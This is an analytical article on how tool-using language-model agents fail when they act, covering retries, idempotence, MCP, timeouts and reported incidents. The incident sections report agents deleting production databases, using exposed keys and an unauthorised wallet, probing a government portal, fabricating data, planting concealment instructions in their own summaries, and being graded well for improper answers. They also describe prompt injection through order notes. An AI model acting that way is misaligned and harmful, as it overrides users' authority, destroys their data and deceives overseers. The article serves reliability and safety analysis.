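# How language models fail when they change things in the world, compared with when they only return text

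## From returning text to taking actions

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. On its own, it can draft an email or explain how to issue a refund, and a person decides what to do with the text. Developers increasingly connect these models to other software, so that a model's output can charge a card, send the email, edit a file or delete a storage volume. Such a system can fail in every way a text generator can, and also in ways more familiar from banking and databases. It can send a payment twice, or stop halfway through a job, after moving the money but before telling the customer.

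Much of the trouble comes from habits that programmers learn while working with text generators. They resend failed requests, ask for several answers and keep the best one, and throw out what they do not like. These habits are sound as long as nothing outside the conversation has changed.

### The text call

A program gets text from a hosted model by sending a request over the internet. The interface described in Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, is stateless by default, meaning that the server doesn't need to keep anything between requests. The program therefore sends the whole conversation each time. In the guide's example, the conversation consists of a greeting, a reply, and a request to describe language models, and the program sends all three messages to get the fourth. The greeting alone counts as 12 tokens of input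 (tokens are the fragments of text by which providers bill), and the three messages together count as 30. Because the request is the only record of the conversation, a developer can even write the model's earlier replies by hand, as in the example.

Retrying is therefore simple. If the reply is lost or useless, the program sends the same request again, and the new reply doesn't depend on the old one. The same guide includes a program that asks a multiple-choice question and checks that the answer is A, B or C. If the check fails for a reason other than a length limit or a refusal, Anthropic advises developers to send the request again or report the failure, which is good advice for a multiple-choice question.

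A beta feature called message threads is an exception to the default. It lets the server keep the conversation, so each later request carries only the new messages. A thread still holds only a conversation. It expires five minutes after its last request, and the server deletes it within an hour of its last use.

### Adding tools

A tool is an operation that a developer offers to the model, with a name, a description and a list of the arguments it takes. A tool call is a reply in which the model names a tool and fills in its arguments, making a structured request that ordinary software then executes. The harness is the software around the model that sends it text, executes its tool calls and handles errors. A model that runs in a loop, calling tools, reading the results and choosing the next step, is an agent. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that the model "never runs anything on its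 own." The model's input contains the tool's description and later its result, but not the code that runs to produce that result.

Suppose a shop's support agent has three tools, `find_order`, `refund_payment` and `send_email`. A member of staff types that the kettle in order 1182 arrived broken, and asks the agent to refund the customer and let her know. The harness sends this message to the model along with the descriptions of the three tools. The model replies with a call to `find_order`. The harness looks the order up and finds that the customer paid $40 by card, has had no refund, and left an email address. It then sends a second request, containing everything so far plus the order record, and this time the model writes:

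```json
{"name": "refund_payment", "arguments": {"order": "1182", "amount": 40}}
```

So far the call is only text, and if the harness stopped here, the customer's card would be unchanged. The harness passes the call to the payment service, which refunds the $40 and returns a refund number. The harness includes that number in a third request to the model. The model replies with a call to `send_email`, and the harness sends the message and reports this in a fourth request. The model has no more tools to call, so it writes a sentence to the member of staff confirming the refund, and the loop ends. Each tool call also carries an identifier that lets the harness match a result to the call that produced it, as Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* explains.

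That makes four requests to the model, three tool calls and two changes in the world. Each request is still stateless. The harness could send the fourth one ten times and just get ten versions of the closing sentence, because the history already records the refund. But if the harness starts again from the opening message, the history is empty. The model will then probably write `refund_payment` a second time, and the harness will execute it, unless the model sees in the order record that the shop has already issued the refund.

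One request to a model can also trigger several operations. Anthropic runs web search, page fetching and code execution on its own servers, and the model can go through several rounds of tool use before the developer receives any reply. If it reaches a limit on rounds, the reply is marked as paused and the work is incomplete.

### Effects, reads, writes and repeats

An effect is a change that a tool call makes outside the conversation, such as a payment, a sent message or a deleted file. A tool call that has an effect is a write, and one that only retrieves information is a read. In the refund task, `find_order` is a read and the other two calls are writes.

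*HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, 2022), the standard for the protocol between browsers and web servers, calls a type of request "safe" if the client neither asks for nor expects any change on the server. The definition depends on what the client asked for, so a server may still log each safe request, and a click on an advertisement may still charge the advertiser. The standard also warns site owners about web addresses containing something like `page?do=delete`, where merely fetching the address performs a deletion. Search engines use programs that fetch every link they find, and such a program would delete page after page without anyone having asked for it. Tools carry the same risk, because a tool named `find_order` may also change data, depending on its code.

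The other property that matters is idempotence. An operation is idempotent if carrying it out several times leaves the same state as carrying it out once. If *s* is the state of the world and *f* is the operation, the condition is *f*(*f*(*s*)) = *f*(*s*) for every *s*. Setting a support ticket's status to "closed" is idempotent, because the ticket is closed after one call and still closed after five. Deleting order 1182 is too, since the order stays gone after the first call. Adding 10 to an account balance is not idempotent, because a balance of 50 becomes 60 after one call and 70 after two. Neither is sending an email, because a second call puts a second copy in the inbox.

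Whether an operation is idempotent can depend on how it is worded. "Delete order 1182" is idempotent, while "delete the most recent order" removes a different order each time. A sequence of idempotent operations may also not be idempotent as a whole. An agent that reads a balance, adds 10 and sets the account to the result has used only idempotent operations, yet every run of the sequence adds another 10. This matters for agents because a model routinely reads a value and writes back a new one based on it. Idempotence also covers only repeats with nothing in between. If the customer reopens her ticket after the first "set status to closed", a late second copy of the same request closes it again.

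Whether a call is idempotent also depends on whose state counts. Fielding and his co-authors define idempotence by the intended effect "on the server". When the group that maintains the standard discussed adding those words, Mougin (2013) objected on its mailing list that a request's intended effect may go far beyond the server, so a request could be idempotent for the server's state but not for the rest of the world. The words were added anyway, which is defensible for a web standard because a protocol can hardly account for everything a server sets off. For an agent, though, Mougin's objection is right. If the ticket system emails the customer each time it receives "set status to closed", a second call leaves the ticket unchanged but sends the customer a second email. Idempotence here therefore refers to all outside state that the call touches.

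An idempotent action can still cause harm. Under the web standard, for example, deletion is idempotent but not safe. Repeating a deletion does no further damage, but if the agent picked the wrong storage volume, the first call has already done all the damage.

Fielding and colleagues allow a client to retry an idempotent request automatically if the connection breaks before the reply arrives. They advise against automatically retrying other requests unless the client can tell that the request is in fact idempotent or that the first attempt never took effect. They note that some clients take the riskier approach of guessing. A text call to a model is usually sent as a POST, the web's general-purpose request type, which doesn't guarantee idempotence. Programmers still retry these calls freely because they know that each one only produces text and a charge for it. They can no longer assume this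 when the call can trigger a tool that moves money.

### What no longer holds

Five assumptions come with the text call, usually unstated, and each breaks when a tool call writes.

| Assumption | Text call | Write |
|---|---|---|
| A retry costs only money | The second answer takes the place of the first | The second refund adds to the first |
| The caller can throw away an unwanted output | Deleting the text removes all of it | The email stays in the customer's inbox |
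| A call ends within a known time | A length cap and a time limit bound it | The time limit ends the wait, while the action may still be under way |
| Attempts are independent | Every attempt starts from the same input | The first attempt changes what the second one finds |
| Someone reads the output before it has consequences | A person reads the draft, then acts on it | The harness executes the call, and a person reads about it later |

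Because of the difference in the fourth row, running a task several times and keeping the best run, a common way to get better results from a model, no longer works. Drafting an apology five times costs five times as much as drafting it once, but does no harm. Running the refund task five times may produce five refunds. Or the model may issue a refund on the first run and find the order already settled on the other four, which makes those runs attempts at a different task.

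The software downstream determines which column a call belongs in. A plain text call belongs in the right column as soon as a program publishes or executes the reply without a person reading it first.

### A stateless protocol and a world that keeps its state

Much of the traffic between agents and tools now passes through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface that means developers don't have to write a separate connection for every pairing of agent and service. An MCP client in the harness communicates with an MCP server in front of the tools. The specification's page *Tools* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) describes an exchange much like the refund task. The client fetches a list of tools from the server, the model selects one, the client sends the server the tool's name and arguments, and the result goes back to the model. A server can attach hints about how a tool behaves,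 but clients must treat them as untrusted unless they trust the server. The page also recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, but the protocol doesn't prescribe how to involve one, so whether the fifth assumption in the table holds depends on whoever builds the application.

The protocol is widely used. When the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) released its latest revision, dated 28 July 2026, they reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), published the same day, put the figure at more than 400 million, four times what it was at the start of the year. Downloads include automated builds and are a poor measure of how many agents are in use.

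That revision made the protocol stateless. Previously, a client opened with a handshake, and the server returned a session number that the client attached to every later request, as the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) showed when they published the release candidate in May. The number tied the client to the copy of the server that had issued it. The new version has no handshake or session. Each request carries its own protocol version and a list of the client's capabilities, so any copy of the server can handle it. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026), a server may not infer anything from earlier requests, even those on the same connection.

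MCP dropped sessions because programs did not agree on what a session was. Alexander (2026), in *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles*, the proposal behind the change, found that ChatGPT opened a new session for every tool call, most desktop programs kept one session from launch until they closed, and web applications typically opened one per page load. If a tool stored a shopping cart under the session number, ChatGPT would lose the cart before the next call, and a desktop program would share one cart among all its open conversations. The Agentic AI Foundation describes this sharing as a security risk, because two conversations could end up sharing state through one server, letting instructions from one influence the other.

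In a random sample of 1,000 open-source MCP servers, which a language model sorted into categories, Alexander found that 90% never referred to the session number in their own code and only 2.5% stored application state under it. These figures understate how many servers hold state, because the survey looked only for the session number. Servers that run on the user's own computer never had one, but they can still hold state, for example by keeping a browser window open for as long as they run. Alexander says such servers are the most common stateful kind.

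To keep state from one call to the next, the server now issues an identifier, called a handle, which the model passes back in later calls. In the maintainers' example, the model calls `create_basket` and the result contains the identifier `bsk_a1b2c3`. The model then calls `add_item` with that identifier to put shoes in the basket, and `checkout` with the same identifier to pay. The server stores the basket's contents and uses the identifier to look them up. The protocol treats the handle as ordinary text, and many services already worked this way. GitHub returns a number for each proposed code change, and Stripe, the payment company, returns an identifier for each customer. In the refund task, the order number 1182 serves the same purpose.

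Handles let the agent choose what to share. In Alexander's example, several agents research products in parallel. They should all fill one basket, but each needs its own browser so that they don't disturb one another. A single session forces them to share both or neither, whereas handles let them all use one `basket_id` and each take a separate `browser_id`. However, the model now has to copy the identifier correctly from call to call. It may get a character wrong, or lose the handle when the harness shortens a long conversation to save space, leaving a basket on the server that the model can no longer refer to. Alexander replies that models already copy file paths and other long identifiers reliably, and that a careless summary would lose track of a session's basket just as easily. The first point is fair for current models, but the second concedes that the problem remains.

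Statelessness here describes the messages, so the basket still fills and the card still gets charged. Shops have long run this way on the web's own protocol, which Fielding and colleagues also class as stateless. The maintainers make the same point under the heading "Stateless protocol, stateful applications". The distinction matters for another major change in the July revision, in which the maintainers removed the way to resume a reply that breaks off in transit. According to the list of changes in the Model Context Protocol (2026), the client must now issue the request again, as a new request with a new number. The server treats the broken connection as a cancellation and, under the rules in the Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP*, should stop work "as soon as practical", which may be after the shoes have gone into the basket. This works well for a search, but with `add_item` the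 second request looks exactly like one from a customer who wants two pairs, unless the tool accepts a label that marks repeats, known as an idempotency key.

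## Wrong text and wrong actions

An agent can do far more harm with a single wrong request than by repeating a correct one. For example, if it repeats an `add_item` call for a pair of shoes the customer wanted, the basket will contain a second pair.

### One mistake, as advice and as an API call

Software companies usually run two copies of their system: production, which customers use, and staging, where developers try out changes. Each copy stores its data on volumes, which are disks the company rents from a hosting provider. Suppose a model concludes from what it has read that a certain volume belongs only to staging, when the volume actually holds production data.

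A chat assistant that reaches this conclusion tells an engineer that she can safely delete the volume. She may know better and ignore the advice. If she doesn't, she still has to open the provider's website, find the volume and delete it under her own account, and at any step she may notice which service is using it.

An agent turns the same conclusion into a request to the provider's API, the interface through which other programs send it commands: `volumeDelete(volumeId: "3d2c42fb-...")`. The identifier doesn't show whether the volume belongs to staging or production. The provider's software deletes the volume after checking that the request is well formed and carries a valid credential. At the hosting company Railway in April 2026, a user who deleted a volume on the website had 48 hours to undo it, while the API deleted it immediately (Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database.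 Guardrails fix that*, Railway blog).

The model is equally likely to be wrong whether it gives advice or acts directly, but wrong advice causes data loss only if someone acts on it. Let *q* be the chance that the model's conclusion is wrong, *a* the chance that a reader acts on a wrong conclusion, and *L* the size of the resulting loss. The expected loss is *q* × *a* × *L* when the model gives advice and *q* × *L* when it acts directly. If engineers act on one in five wrong conclusions, giving the same model access to the API multiplies the expected loss by five without changing *q*, which is all that a test of the model's answers measures.

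The difference disappears as *a* approaches 1. An engineer who pastes in every command the assistant suggests gets the same result as an agent would, only a few seconds later. Wrong text can also do more harm than a wrong action, since thousands of people may follow the same bad medical advice. But each of them can question the advice before following it, which they can't do when a model acts directly.

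In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed a run that contains both kinds of mistake. According to the company's summary in IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026), a model was answering a routine question about earnings in a California county. It searched public code repositories, found an exposed API key, and used it without authorization. When it still couldn't get the figures, it invented some and presented them as data from the requested source. A reader could have checked the invented figures against that source, but nobody had a chance to object before the model used the key.

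Generated code falls between text and action. A script does nothing until someone runs it, so a reviewer has time to read it, but once started it may perform hundreds of operations without waiting for approval. The reviewer may also find nothing wrong with the code itself, because the harm can depend on where it runs. In *How to Forensically Investigate a Database Wipe*, the software company Wisp traced the loss of a database to a command that had picked up production login details from an `.env` file, a settings file in the project folder. Without that file, according to Wisp, the same command would have worked on a local database and damaged nothing.

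### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS sells software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, written a day after the incident, its founder, Crane, describes a coding agent (Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6) working on a routine task in the company's staging environment on the afternoon of Friday, 24 April 2026. The agent found that some login details didn't match the system they were for, and set out to fix this by deleting a volume at Railway.

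To do that, the agent needed a token, a string of characters that a program presents in place of a password. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, and Crane writes that nobody there knew it could do anything else, but it could also delete production volumes. The agent sent one `volumeDelete` request, and nine seconds later the production database was gone. The backups that PocketOS could see were gone too, because Railway kept them on the same volume. The newest backup that Crane could restore was three months old.

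On Saturday morning people arrived at rental counters to collect their cars, and the firms had no record of them. Crane restored the old backup and spent the day helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Firms that had signed up in the previous three months were missing from the restored database, although the payment company Stripe was still billing them. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data.

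The data was recovered after about three days. *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) quotes Crane's post of Monday, 27 April, announcing that Railway's chief executive had just told him the data was back. Abdelwahab also writes that the customer has all its data again. Accounts that rely only on Crane's first post make the loss look permanent.

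Crane and Railway disagree on two points. Crane writes that Railway's tokens couldn't be restricted, so each one gave full control. Abdelwahab lists four levels of access, down to a single project, and says this token had the broadest. He concedes that the page for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest path gave more access than the work required. On the backups, Crane quotes Railway's documentation, which warned that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Abdelwahab replies that the company also keeps disaster backups at another site, and that the deletion made the customer's ordinary backups look unavailable. Both accounts of the backups can be right, because PocketOS couldn't itself reach any backup from the last three months, and Railway could recover the data in a way that PocketOS didn't know about.

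Railway's account confirms that the agent found the token on the user's machine, that the token had full access, and that the API deleted the volume immediately. Crane is the only source for the nine-second figure, the task and the credential mismatch.

Abdelwahab also explains that the API had no delay because customers' deployment scripts had always relied on it to carry out valid requests at once. A person writes such a script in advance and knows why each command is there, whereas the agent chose its command during the task. Watching the agent would hardly have helped, since nobody can read, understand and cancel a request in nine seconds. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports another case, in which Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code allegedly deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds.

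### What the "confession" is worth

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent for an explanation. The reply listed the rules the agent had broken and stated that it had guessed, without checking, that the deletion would affect only staging. Crane presents the reply as an admission on the record.

A model generates such a reply in the same way as any other text. By then its input contained the rules, the deletion request and a question from the owner of the lost data. An apologetic list of broken rules is a likely continuation of that input, whatever caused the request. The reply is fair evidence that the model had the rules in its input, because it quotes them, and Crane says the wording fits both Cursor's published instructions and his own project's. A log of the agent's tool calls would settle some of its other statements, such as that it never read Railway's documentation, but could not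 confirm that it "guessed". The mistaken belief about staging is therefore only a plausible cause of the deletion.

Text that a model writes before it acts is somewhat better evidence of why it acted than an explanation it gives afterward, because the earlier text was part of the input that produced the tool call. It can still omit whatever led the model to make that call. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), which proposes a framework for investigating such cases, recommends that companies keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the agent's tools, none of which depends on the model's own explanation.

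### A live database in the wrong field

In late July 2026, a developer was reworking part of a personal website with Claude Opus 5. The developer connected the agent directly to the site's live database, hosted by Supabase, and allowed it to run commands and fix problems on its own. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* that the contents of the database were gone ten minutes later. The Russian title, "The database is destroyed. I am to blame," quotes the agent's message to the developer.

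The agent was using Prisma, a tool that manages changes to a database's structure. To plan a change, older versions of Prisma replay all of the project's earlier changes in a disposable "shadow" database. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026), a post on the blog of the company that makes Prisma, explains that the tool wipes the shadow database at the start of every run without asking. The agent ran `prisma migrate diff` and entered the live database's address as the shadow database's. Prisma wiped the live database and began rebuilding its structure from an outdated list of changes. This erased the contents of all 22 tables, which included users, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. Two of the tables were not recreated, even as empty tables, because the old list had no record of them.

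The command's name suggests that it only compares two things, so a person skimming the agent's log might well have assumed that it only reads data. It does only read the database in the main field, but it deletes the one in the shadow field.

After a few minutes the agent wrote that it had to stop and check for damage, and then reported what it had done. The developer restored most of the content from backups and other sources. This account rests on one person's Reddit post, so AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) describes the reset as reported. Madden mentions what seems to be the same case, without naming the model, and confirms that the tool behaves as the developer described. Madden's post promotes a new version of Prisma that has no shadow database, but Madden also admits that the old design was dangerous, which a vendor has little reason to invent.

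### An agent in a Medicare portal

In the third case, on 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI model was trying to answer a question about Australian spending on medicines during an evaluation. The model lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then retrieved both public and non-public data from a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives this sequence in a timeline based on correspondence that the government released in November.

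On 10 September, almost three months after the event, OpenAI emailed its own account to the agency that runs the portal. OpenAI said the model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through its public reporting interface, without an account or password. The model read parts of program files and settings, listed files, and created and read back a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records or credentials or deleted anything.

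Whether this was a break-in is disputed. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called it unauthorised access, as reported in Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, found in archived copies of the site that its own code pointed to an address that required no login, so the agent may simply have followed the code to that address. When Martin wrote, neither the government nor OpenAI had released its logs or said which technique the agent used. The email makes the innocent explanation harder to defend, because even if a server accepts anyone's requests for statistics, that doesn't give visitors permission to run instructions on it or create files.

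The accounts of what the model read also conflict. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* mentions aggregate statistics and internal file names. 24tv.ua's *ШІ-агент OpenAI за власним рішенням зламав урядові бази даних Австралії*, a Ukrainian report, says the model did read credentials, but it relies on another site's summary of a later OpenAI statement. The email is a better source than this third-hand report, although it is also OpenAI's own account of what its model did.

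No one has reported that the agent changed anything on the portal apart from the test file. Most of its actions were reads, which shows that a read can also be a wrong action. A read leaves the server unchanged, but nobody can undo the disclosure of what was read.

### How actions go wrong

In the Claude Opus 5 case, the agent chose a suitable operation but gave it the wrong target. The command would have been routine if the same field had held the address of an empty test database. A check on the form of the request can't catch this kind of error, because the live address is as valid as the test one.

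Other actions affect more than anyone expects. PocketOS had a token with more permissions than its owners knew, and deleting one volume also deleted the backups they could see. Wisp's command inherited a production login. Madden cites a case where a request to change one database field led to the deletion of 87 tables, because a settings file pointed at production and the tool didn't check. In such cases, people are often as mistaken as the model about what an action will affect, and a token with fewer permissions limits the damage whoever made the mistake.

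Many wrong actions start as fixes that nobody asked for. The PocketOS agent deleted a volume to get past an obstacle, though it had no instruction to delete anything. OpenAI's disclosures include a milder example, which IT-Online also reprints. A user asked for the names of lakes above a certain size. The agent worked out the correct answer with a short program, but its instructions called for a citation from the web, so it uploaded the file to the internet and cited that without asking the user. The only fault was the upload. Developers can't simply forbid such behaviour, because agents are useful largely because they can get past obstacles unaided.

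Error messages can make this worse. Madden points out that when a database tool blocks a dangerous command, the error message often includes a way to override the block, such as "Use the --accept-data-loss flag to ignore the data loss warnings". Whoever wrote the message assumed that a person would stop and think about the words "data loss". An agent trying to make the command succeed tends to add the flag.

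Better information might have prevented all of these cases, but it would have made little difference in others, where the agent had the facts and went beyond its authority anyway. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes a test on 26 June in which an OpenAI model found a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers hadn't given it, and paid from it to complete its task. The reasoning it wrote before the payment included the question of whether it had permission, followed by an argument that the wallet's details were public, so anyone could steal the money at any time. In another run, a model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had at first blocked it. The question of whether this was ethical came up repeatedly in its reasoning. The Medicare case probably belongs with these two, since the agent had already been refused data elsewhere.

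Training may encourage this. In the hospital run, a second model graded the answers and marked some of the improperly obtained ones correct. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whom Forlini quotes, argues that a scoring program rewards cheating that it fails to detect, which makes the same cheating more likely next time.

We can't determine from the public record how common each type is. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue kept by an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent both overstepped its task and deceived someone about it. But METR includes only deliberate acts, which rules out errors such as mistyping a database address, and it selected cases from its own tests because they were interesting. More than half of the 44 come from public documents, mostly from Anthropic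 and OpenAI, so the list also reflects which companies publish.

### Instructions planted in data

An agent can also follow instructions from someone who has no authority to give them. Tool results reach the model in the same input as the user's request. In the refund example, a customer could write in an order's delivery notes that support staff have approved a full refund. `find_order` returns the notes with the rest of the record. The model may treat that line as an instruction and write a valid call to `refund_payment`, for the right order and within its permissions.

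The usual name for this is prompt injection. It can also affect a model that only drafts text, but then a member of staff sees a draft announcing a refund that nobody approved and can question it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* classes prompt injection as a contextual cause of incidents, because the fault lies in what surrounds the model. The framework treats a misread request as a cognitive cause, and flaws in training data as a cause within the system. The distinction affects the remedy, because a clearer request from the user does not protect against an order note that a stranger wrote.

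Planted instructions can also come from the model itself. When a conversation grows too long, a harness may have the model summarise it and continue from the summary. OpenAI found 27 summaries in which an unreleased model had inserted unrelated instructions, including instructions to disregard its normal constraints. During the training of another model, GPT‑5.6 Sol, many copies wrote summaries with instructions to conceal mistakes from the user, and some included an instruction to invent missing historical data without saying so. The models then continued their work from these summaries. A filter that inspects only text from outside sources would have missed the inserted instructions.

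### Errors over many steps

A refund takes three tool calls, but a long programming task can take hundreds. If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and the steps are independent, it gets all *n* of them right with probability *p*ⁿ. For *p* = 0.99 and *n* = 100, that is about 37%. At the same *p*, half of tasks contain an error by step 69. To complete 100 steps without an error 90% of the time, the agent needs to get each step right about 99.9% of the time.

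By the same arithmetic, about 63% of the 100-step plans a chat assistant writes will contain an error. But the reader receives the whole plan before anyone carries it out, so they can check it for errors first.

The steps in a real task aren't independent. The chance of a run without errors is always the product *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ, where each factor is the chance of getting that step right after getting all the earlier ones right. The 37% figure assumes that every factor is 99%. An average of 99% over many tasks doesn't guarantee that, because errors tend to cluster in the hard tasks. Suppose that nine tasks in ten are easy, with one error per 1,000 steps, and the tenth is hard, with 91 errors per 1,000. The average error rate is still 1%, but the agent now completes 81% of its 100-step tasks without an error instead of 37%, and it almost always fails on the hard ones.

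Because errors cluster, a task that goes wrong also tends to go wrong in several places. An agent that mistakes a production volume for a staging volume may rely on that mistake in its next ten steps.

The simple formula also counts every error as final, although agents notice and repair many of them. Let *e* be the chance of an error at each step, *u* the share of errors whose effects nobody can repair, and *d* the share of the remaining errors that the agent repairs in time. If steps are again independent, the chance of ending without lasting damage is

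(1 − *e*(*u* + (1 − *u*)(1 − *d*)))ⁿ

With *e* = 1%, 100 steps and no irreparable errors, an agent that repairs 90% of its mistakes succeeds about 90% of the time, compared with 37% if it repairs none. If one error in five is irreparable and the agent repairs 90% of the rest, its success rate drops to 76%. Repairing all of the rest would raise it to only 82%. These inputs are invented, but they illustrate that once an agent is good at repair, irreparable errors account for most of the remaining risk.

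Nobody has measured *d* in the cases above, and the anecdotes conflict. Abdelwahab writes that an agent that has made a mistake tends to keep going and may do more damage while trying to fix it. But the developer whose Supabase database was emptied reported that the agent stopped and admitted its mistake, though by then the 22 tables had been reset. A repair can also go wrong itself. Some errors go unnoticed for a long time. OpenAI's security team recorded the Medicare incident almost two months after it happened, and the company discovered the wallet payment in September, more than two months after it was made.

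The value of *u* depends largely on the systems around the model. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent with access to a production server that reportedly wiped a finished season, leaving the show unable to air. PocketOS seemed to be in a similar position for three days. Railway has since applied its 48-hour delay to deletions made through its API, so the same request from the same model could now be undone within two days.

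## When no reply arrives: did the action happen?

An agent can also send the right request to the right service, get no reply, and not know whether the action took place. Suppose the shop's agent has another tool, `create_charge`, and uses it to charge a customer $40 for order 1207. The harness sends the request to the payment service, receives nothing for 30 seconds, then closes the connection and returns `timeout` to the model. Sending the request again may charge the customer twice, but giving up may leave the shop unpaid.

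### What may have happened to the request

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, lists five possibilities and calls them outcome states.

| Outcome state | What happened | What the caller sees |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | The request never reached the service, or the service failed before acting on it | A timeout |
| Committed | The service charged the card, but the reply never arrived (a lost acknowledgement) | A timeout |
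| Late | The request is still on its way, and the service will charge the card after the caller has stopped waiting (a late commit) | A timeout |
| Partial | The request covered several charges, and the service made some of them before it stopped | A timeout |
| Duplicated | The network or a queue delivered the request twice, and the service charged the card both times (a redelivery) | An ordinary success message |

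Four of the five can look identical to the caller. A server error is no clearer than a timeout, because HTTP status code 500 means only that something went wrong inside the server. The server may have crashed before it charged the card, or afterward, while preparing the reply. After a redelivery, the caller has no reason even to look further.

In Li's definition, two outcome states *s* and *s′* are observation-equivalent for a reply *o* if the reply is equally likely in both, P(*o* | *s*) = P(*o* | *s′*), and every read the caller makes before the effect becomes visible returns the same result in both. The caller then can't choose a different action for each state. It can only look for more evidence or choose an action that is harmless in both.

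Sun (2026) built a test of this problem, *Did It Happen?*, from 81 templates for software engineering tasks. In each pair of scenarios, the agent gets the same timeout, but the action has taken effect in only one. An agent therefore can't do well by always retrying, which duplicates the action in one scenario, or by never retrying, which leaves the work undone in the other. According to Li's summary, five models retried blindly about half the time unless they had a stable idempotency key or a way to query the operation's status. The test doesn't cover partial execution or reads that lag behind writes.

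Li borrowed the pairing to check that nothing revealed the hidden state. In 87% of matched pairs, the agent took the same first action after the timeout whether or not the write had taken effect. Two independent runs of the same scenario agreed in 82% of cases.

### The Two Generals' Problem

Computer scientists described this kind of uncertainty long before there were AI agents. Akkoyunlu, Ekanadham and Huber published a thought experiment about it in 1975, which Jim Gray later named after two generals. Two armies must attack a city at the same moment, but their generals can communicate only by messengers, whom the enemy may capture. If one general proposes nine o'clock, she can't count on the other to attack until his confirmation arrives. He can't know that it arrived unless she confirms it, and her confirmation needs confirming too, and so on.

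No number of messages can guarantee that the two generals attack together. Suppose some plan works, and take the one that needs the fewest messages. The sender of the last message can't tell whether it arrived, so he attacks either way. The plan has to work even if the enemy captures that messenger, so the other general must also attack without the message. The last message is therefore unnecessary, which contradicts the assumption that no working plan needs fewer messages.

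Like the general whose messenger hasn't come back, the harness can't tell whether its message arrived. But charging a card is easier than coordinating an attack, because the two sides don't have to act at the same time and the payment service has a record of what it did. The harness can check that record later, though the result is conclusive only if it can no longer change.

### Checking first, and why it can fail

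A read-back is a read made after an unclear write to check whether the write took effect. In the example, the agent would list the customer's charges and send the request again only if the $40 charge is missing. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, built this check into a wrapper, a layer of software between the model and its tools. In a simulator with two workflows, checking the service's state before allowing a retry made the agent more reliable. A read-back is clearly better than retrying blindly and works when the acknowledgement was lost, but it can't handle a request that is still on its way, as two versions of the $40 charge show.

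| Time | The first request disappeared | The first request is slow | What the agent sees in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The harness sends the charge | The harness sends the charge | Nothing yet |
| 30 s | No charge exists | No charge exists | A timeout |
| 35 s | No charge exists | No charge exists | An empty list of charges |
| 40 s | The second request charges $40 | The second request charges $40 | Success |
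| 90 s | Nothing happens | The first request arrives and charges another $40 | Nothing |
| Customer pays | $40 | $80 | |

The customer paid twice even though the list of charges at 35 seconds was accurate in both columns and the agent had by then done what careful programmers recommend.

Waiting longer or checking more cleverly doesn't remove the problem. Li's Proposition 1 concerns a write that isn't idempotent, accepts no key, and times out. Suppose a policy decides only from what it observes, and always completes the task within some fixed time after the timeout when the first request is lost. That policy will always produce a duplicate when the first request is slow enough.

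1. If the first request has disappeared, only a second request can charge the card. The policy completes the task within *T*, so it sends that second request no later than *t*₀ + *T*.
2. Now suppose that the first request is merely slow and takes effect at *t*₀ + δ, where δ is longer than *T*. Until *t*₀ + δ no charge from the first request exists, so every read returns the same result as in the world where the request disappeared.
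3. The policy has seen the same things in both worlds, so it does the same thing, and again sends the second request no later than *t*₀ + *T*.
4. At *t*₀ + δ the first request takes effect as well, and the customer has paid twice.

Li states the result for δ > *T* + λ, where λ is the time a completed write takes to show up in reads, but δ > *T* is enough for these steps. A policy that checks every minute for ten minutes before retrying fails if the first request takes eleven minutes. The proof doesn't depend on how intelligent the policy is, so a better model can't avoid this failure.

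The argument also applies to policies that act partly at random. If a policy completes the task in 90% of runs where the request was lost, it must send a second request in those runs. It sends one just as often when the original is only slow, so it causes duplicates in at least 90% of the slow runs. Retrying less often reduces duplicates but leaves more tasks undone when requests are lost.

Instead of completing the task itself, the agent can hand the question to a person or report that it doesn't know the outcome. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution*, argue that such a task may legitimately stay unresolved, and their evaluation counts this outcome separately from success and failure. The service can also make retrying safe by recognising a repeated request from its idempotency key and ignoring it.

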